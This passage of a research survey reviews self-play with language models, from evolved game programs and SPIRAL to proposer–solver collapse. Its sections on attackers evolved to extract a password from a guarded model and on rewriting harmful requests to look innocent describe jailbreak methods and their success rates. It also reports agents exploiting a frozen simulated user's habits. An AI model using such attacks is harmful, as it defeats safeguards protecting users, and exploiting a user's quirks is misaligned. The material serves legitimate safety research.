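Repeated best response in rock-paper-scissors would never improve in this way. The difference may be due to the search, which began every round with all the past champions in its grid, whatever the history length. Old strategies were still available to edit, even when candidates no longer had to beat them.

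The number of three-program cycles fell by 77% when candidates faced the last ten champions instead of only the latest. Each result averaged 20 battles from random starting positions, so some of these cycles may have arisen by chance between evenly matched programs.

### What the runs converged on

Kumar and colleagues also used their 96 runs to check whether different starting points led to similar champions. They described each champion's behaviour by its scores against all the human test programs. These profiles became more alike across runs over the rounds, although the source code stayed as varied as before, as measured with a text-embedding model. The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. According to the fitted curve, full convergence would take exponentially many rounds.

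Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits, such as eyes. But part of the convergence may come from how it is measured. Two programs that beat every test opponent have nearly the same profile even if they win in different ways, so profiles must become similar as scores approach the maximum.

The runs also all used GPT-4.1 mini, the same manual with example programs, and the same scoring rule, which rewards survival. They may have converged on the kind of program that GPT-4.1 mini writes well. Larger models brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests, but Kumar and colleagues didn't report whether those models' champions behaved the same way.

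The runs were not converging on an unbeatable strategy. One of the champions that Kumar and colleagues picked out for its strength beats 254 of the 317 human programs, ties with 14 and loses to the other 49. A search for programs that beat this champion might well find more. They had used such searches against human programs with great success, but reported none against their own final champions.

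### Past champions and lucky winners

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) also added past champions to the set of opponents, in a capture-the-flag game between teams of three. Their system gave extra weight to the opponent that the current champion did worst against. Its best version won 61.7% of games against five opponents not used in training. The better of two rival systems, which used the same language model but a fixed set of opponents, won 34.2%. All the systems ran for the same number of steps, but Li and colleagues' used more computation on testing.

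It is unclear how much of this gain came from the past champions. Removing them lowered a combined score of wins and margins from 0.521 to 0.450, but this was a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. Removing the longer test matches lowered the score further, to 0.385. Scores from three games per opponent correlated only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so a search that relied on three games would often keep the luckier program. Pollack and Blair's first backgammon players got worse for the same reason.

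### Games the model already knows

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, tested how much the competition itself contributes. In their game Car Tag, a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply chases a slower evader that can. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side under each of four methods:

| Method | Does the model see match results? | Programs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | No | The latest for each side |
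| Vanilla self-play | Yes | The latest for each side |
| Novelty search | Yes | Every new kind of program |
| Quality-diversity | Yes | Every new kind, and the better of two similar programs |

Only quality-diversity produced highly rated programs for both sides, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Even the open-loop method produced pursuers that did better than two human-designed ones. The best pursuers used established methods such as Monte Carlo tree search. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model already knew good control strategies from textbooks and public code, which would have left little for competition to improve.

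They therefore tried a less familiar game, in which a program tries to get a secret password out of a guarded language model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the attackers, all three methods that used match results found ways past six of the seven built-in defences. The open-loop method was reliable only against the two weakest and never got past the fifth or sixth. Feedback clearly helped in this game, but the attackers were specialists, and none got past the seventh defence, which combined the checks of four others.

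When the model wrote defenders instead, all the methods soon found defenders that stopped 18 selected attackers. These attackers could not adapt, so new attackers might still beat the defenders, as retrained adversaries beat KataGo. Dharna and colleagues did not measure exploitability in either game.

### Writing best responses

A language model can also supply the best responses in policy-space response oracles. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) had a model write checkers programs to play against the Nash mixture of existing ones. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this approach and tested it against outside opponents. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of the game and either the code of opposing programs or a summary of it.

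In the simplest version, the model's first attempt joined the population. Another version allowed up to ten rewrites if the program lost to the mixture. A third used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many variants of a program in parallel. Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against the 43 tournament entries that Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues had used. The worst loss below is each mixture's result against the entry that did best against it.

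| Method | Average winnings per match | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Rewriting, with code from up to five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| One attempt, with a summary of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| One attempt, with no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Policy-space response oracles with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |

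The model wrote programs that won 135 points a match on average even without any information on its opponents. Much of the average score therefore seems to come from what the model had learned in training. Information on opponents made the most difference in the worst case. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the training data probably covered rock-paper-scissors strategies, but point out that the model still had to respond to a new mixture of programs each round.

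The neural-network version was a weak baseline, because throwing at random would average about zero against every opponent, which is better on both measures. Contextual regret minimisation, a self-play method without a language model, did better on both measures than all the language-model versions in the table.

The language model did better in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. The AlphaEvolve version won 49.3 on average against three opponents, compared with 39.8 for a near-equilibrium program. It adapted to weak play, winning 110 from an opponent that always calls, while the near-equilibrium program won 62. The AlphaEvolve version's worst loss was 4.4, compared with 58.4 for the neural-network version.

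Hennes and colleagues use this worst loss as an estimate of exploitability, but it is only a lower bound. The loss was to the near-equilibrium program, which doesn't look for weaknesses. A true best response might win much more, as it did in Timbers and colleagues' Leduc experiment.

### Opponents that read the code

Readable programs are easier to check for weaknesses than neural networks. The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest average winnings runs 32 prediction rules and gives far more weight to the rules that have recently been right. It then plays the throw that beats the predicted one. After the opening throw, it uses randomness almost entirely to break ties, so an opponent with a copy of the program could anticipate many of its throws. The language model's explanations are less reliable than the code. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments in their evolved programs may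 be wrong.

Language models don't always play better when they can read an opponent's code. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), models revised their programs between rounds of several games, including Core War. In one Core War experiment, three models could read their opponents' code from the previous round. GPT-5 opened it in only 12.8% of rounds, yet its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points.

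Across all the games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt, but a model loses most often to strong opponents, so its win rate after a loss would be below its overall rate even if it adapted well. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of code and results.

### Evolving the environment

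In *COvolve* (2026), Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues replaced the opponent with a changing environment. GPT-5.2 wrote both the environments and the programs that had to solve them. There were three kinds of task: mazes with locked doors, navigation around obstacles, and driving in a simulated town. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for the latest environment, and the best one joins the population.
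2. Every stored program attempts every stored environment.
3. The success rates determine a Nash mixture of the programs.
4. The model writes several new environments, and the one in which this mixture does worst joins the collection.

An environment designer could cause disengagement by making tasks impossible. Sygkounas and colleagues prevented this by requiring each environment to use built-in functions that keep it solvable.

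The newest program did worse on some earlier environments. The Nash mixture had less of this problem because it could give weight to older programs. But those environments had also determined the mixture's weights, so they were not an independent test. When driving in a new town, the Nash mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the newest program 62%, and an equal mixture of all the programs 13%. With only two training runs, the difference between 71% and 62% is uncertain. The equal mixture probably did badly because it kept using early, weak programs.

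The Nash mixture and the newest program both always succeeded on three standard mazes, but these mazes were easier than the evolved ones. The gradual increase in difficulty also mattered. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked the model to write programs for the hardest environment of each kind without starting on easier ones, it consistently failed. The model's prior knowledge was not enough for these tasks, although it had been enough to write good pursuers in Car Tag.

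## Language models trained by playing against themselves

Competition can also train the language model itself. The model writes moves, answers or questions, a rule or a second model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely. Researchers use the name "self-play" for three designs of this kind:

| Design | What the two roles do | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Game between copies | Both roles play a game such as poker | Yes |
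| Attacker and defender | One role writes requests meant to draw out bad replies, and the other answers them | Mostly |
| Proposer and solver | One role writes problems, and the other solves them | Usually not |

The theory of cycles applies directly only to zero-sum games. R-Zero, a proposer–solver system from 2025, shows why the third design usually falls outside it. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero's rewards. The solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for repetition. There is no answer key, so each of the solver's answers earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise, making the solver's average reward s.

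When s is above one half, the two rewards add up to 1 before the penalty, so one side gains what the other loses. Below one half, both rewards equal s, so both sides gain when the solver's answers agree with each other more often.

*Position*, a set of conference slides by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), calls such systems "Not Real Self-Play" and compares them to a curriculum. It also says that these systems have no Nash equilibrium, which goes too far, because every game with finitely many players and strategies has one. But outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium can be bad for both sides.

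### Simple games as training for reasoning

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game to test whether competition improves reasoning in general. One model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and only the final result earned a reward (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw).

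The two sides' rewards are opposites, which can make training unstable when both sets of rewards update the same model. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from each result, so that the model gets less credit for having the easier role. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, a win (+1) in that role counts as +0.6 and a loss (−1) as −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts as +1.4 and a loss as −0.6.

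Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". With the averages, the model kept writing 1,300–1,500 characters of reasoning, and its score rose from 40% to 47%.

They tested five models on eight benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in percent:

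| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, with gains of up to 10.5 points. The large gains were all in base models, which have had little training in following instructions, while the other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to set out an argument and finish with a usable answer, which ordinary training also teaches.

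SPIRAL's base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player who moved at random. Over six games, including three that were not in the training, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training.

### Fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against a random player made performance collapse. Training against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those from self-play.

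| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, after training against it | Self-play model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of its habits, and the steady one in self-play as a sign that self-play kept providing a challenge. The win rates alone can't establish either, because a model that was improving in general would also win more often against Gemini, and a model that had stopped learning would still win about half its games against its recent self. The benchmark scores are better evidence that self-play taught more.

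Benchmark gains do not measure exploitability, because a mathematics test has no opponent searching for the model's weaknesses. A model could improve on all eight benchmarks while it kept cycling through the same poker strategies. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, which would test the strategy much better than games against Gemini.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers often make language models safer by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model as both attacker and defender at the same time. They applied this method to five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

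The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender replies, and a separate model classifies the request and the reply. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite score. Without harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both roles also earn points for using the right format, and the attacker earns points for preserving the request's original intent, so the full game isn't strictly zero-sum.

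Liu and colleagues proved that in the zero-sum version, a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every request. They assume that a plain refusal scores 0 and that unsafe replies score less. The defender can guarantee 0 by always refusing, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to any request, the attacker would gain by switching to that request, so the two would not be in equilibrium. But "safe" here means safe according to the scoring model, and nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

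Co-training made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 listed tactics. With co-training, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Diversity increased by 17.8% on a measure based on sentence meaning.

The defender also improved on tests outside the game. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions also learned from the original model's replies, to preserve their conversational ability.

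| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |

Co-training did better on three of the four tests. WildJailbreak is the least independent, because the training requests came from the same collection.

Attack methods that adapt to the model's replies come closer to measuring exploitability. Co-training cut the success rate of one such method, PAIR, from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Neither method trains a new attacker against the frozen defender, which is how researchers tested KataGo, so an attacker trained this way might succeed more often.

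### Agents that overfit to one simulated user

Developers often train conversational agents by having another language model play the user. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found that agents overfit when this simulated user never changes. The simulated user tends to respond in a few typical ways, and the agent learns narrow strategies that exploit them. These strategies transfer poorly to other simulated users and to real people.

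Yu and colleagues tested two remedies on three benchmarks involving persuasion, customer service and cooperation. In the first, the simulator writes several possible replies with their probabilities, and one is chosen at random. This improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%. In the second, the agent trains with a population of simulators that also learn, which raised the gain to up to 14%. A study with real users found a similar gain.

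This is the same overfitting that Lanctot and colleagues measured when laser tag agents swapped partners, but it doesn't require competition. Even when a customer and a service agent want the same outcome, the service agent can come to depend on one partner's habits.

A better user simulator can help train agents even if it stays fixed. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. This held for each of the nine unfamiliar models that played the user in the test, though these models are only a stand-in for real users.

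### When a model sets its own problems

Proposer–solver training often helps for a few rounds and then does harm. Li, He and colleagues compared R-Zero with their own method, R-Diverse, on two base models. The table gives average scores in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before | R-Zero, 3 rounds | R-Zero, 5 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
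| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

The smaller model lost almost all of its gains. Over the same rounds, the share of R-Zero's questions that GPT-4o classified as equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording of questions within the current batch. The proposer can therefore reuse questions from earlier batches, or restate a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels.

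R-Diverse stores past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares questions by how they are solved, using another model to translate each one into a short program. The share of repeated questions then fell from 59% to 53%. The smaller model's final score was 52.6 with the full method, 49.6 without the penalty for resembling stored questions, and 50.5 without the comparison of solution methods.

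*OCNR* (2026) attributes the decline to a similar narrowing, in which the proposer drifts towards problems the solver has already trained on. To counter this, it trains a detector to recognise these problems from the solver's internal representations, and lowers the proposer's reward when the detector rates a new problem as too familiar.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, tested both remedies alongside their own method, R-Quest. These are each method's best average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks over five rounds:

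| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

Here R-Diverse beat R-Zero by only 0.7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 3.5 points in its own paper, and OCNR made little difference. But these are best scores, so they leave out any later decline, which both remedies were meant to prevent. In a longer run on the same model, R-Zero fell to about 34.6 after ten rounds, 11.6 points below where it started, while R-Quest reached 51.9.

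Li, Huang and colleagues found that the decline also occurred because many of R-Zero's questions had missing conditions or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the solver's answers moderately agree, and this filter favored invalid ones, so only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid.

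One experiment tested whether invalid questions do harm. The same model was trained on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, the original and one in which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507 invalid questions. The model scored 49.9 after training on the repaired version. After training on the original, it scored 46.5, barely more than before training.

R-Quest trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to check for repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels for the rejection training, so R-Quest's success depends partly on a stronger model's judgement.

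### The filter and the reward

A proposer–solver system must decide which tasks to train on and how to reward the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two choices separately in *Survive or Collapse*. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. A filter ran each program twice and accepted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched the correct output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed.

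They repeated the experiment in a simple made-up language whose programs always return one whole number. The table gives final accuracy, with ranges where they also varied how the proposer's tasks were scored:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correctness | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |
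| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter prevents collapse under any reward, and that none of the rewards they tested is enough without one. The simple language is a partial exception, since rewarding correct answers there kept accuracy near its starting level even without the filter. They explain that the language rules out ambiguous tasks. In Python, the unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, which made even a reward for correctness useless.

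Every task therefore needs a definite answer. The Python filter could check for one by running the code. R-Zero had no such check for its mathematics questions and relied on agreement among the solver's own answers, which favoured invalid questions.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected programs through. With agreement as the reward, accuracy was still 65% when they let 20% through, but only 0.4% when they let 40% through. This collapse was not visible in an average that included other tests. That average was 33%, slightly above its starting level of 31%.

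Even with a perfect filter, the model stopped improving once the solver had learned what it could from the tasks in the training pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered that pool.

### How far the classical explanations apply

Li, He and colleagues call R-Zero's return to old questions "cross-iteration mode cycling". This behavior differs from a nontransitive cycle because the questions don't beat one another. The researchers measured a steady rise in repetition, which is closer to a narrowing range of questions than to strategies that keep returning in order.

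In a test much like a CIAO plot, R-Diverse's solver from each round answered 200 questions from every round. Accuracy on first-round questions rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% for the final solver, so there was no sign of forgetting. A hall of fame keeps bringing old opponents back, whereas R-Diverse's memory mainly pushes the proposer away from old questions, though it also replays some of them to the solver.

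Some of these failures more closely resemble disengagement. Many of the training methods compare several answers to one question and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing if all the answers score the same. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that useful tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. R-Zero's proposer earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree. This is similar to reduced virulence, which rewards parasites for not winning too often.

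R-Zero declined even though it trained only on questions on which the solver's answers moderately agreed. Those answers still received different scores, so there was still a learning signal, but it often rewarded the most common answer to a question that had no right answer. The solver was therefore still learning, partly from bad data, whereas Cartlidge's disengaged populations drifted because selection had stopped.

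The collapse under agreement rewards is a mediocre stable state in nearly the original sense. Suppose 15 of the solver's 16 answers are "0" and the correct answer is "7". If the last answer is also "0", it earns the full reward of 1. If it is "7", it agrees only with itself and earns 1/16. No single answer can earn more by being correct, so agreeing on the wrong answer is an equilibrium. In the unfiltered Python runs, the solver's answers agreed nearly perfectly within about 200 steps, and almost none were correct. This happened faster when the proposer's tasks were scored against the true output, apparently because clear tasks made it easier for the answers to agree.

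Pollack and Blair's backgammon players could also have settled into weak play, but the rules of the game determined who won. In these runs, the solver's own answers determined what counted as correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes one response, which is to have separate populations of models evaluate each other. This makes it harder for a single model to settle on its own mistakes, but models that share a misconception could still agree on a wrong answer. Running the code, as the Python filter did, avoids this problem for tasks a computer can check.
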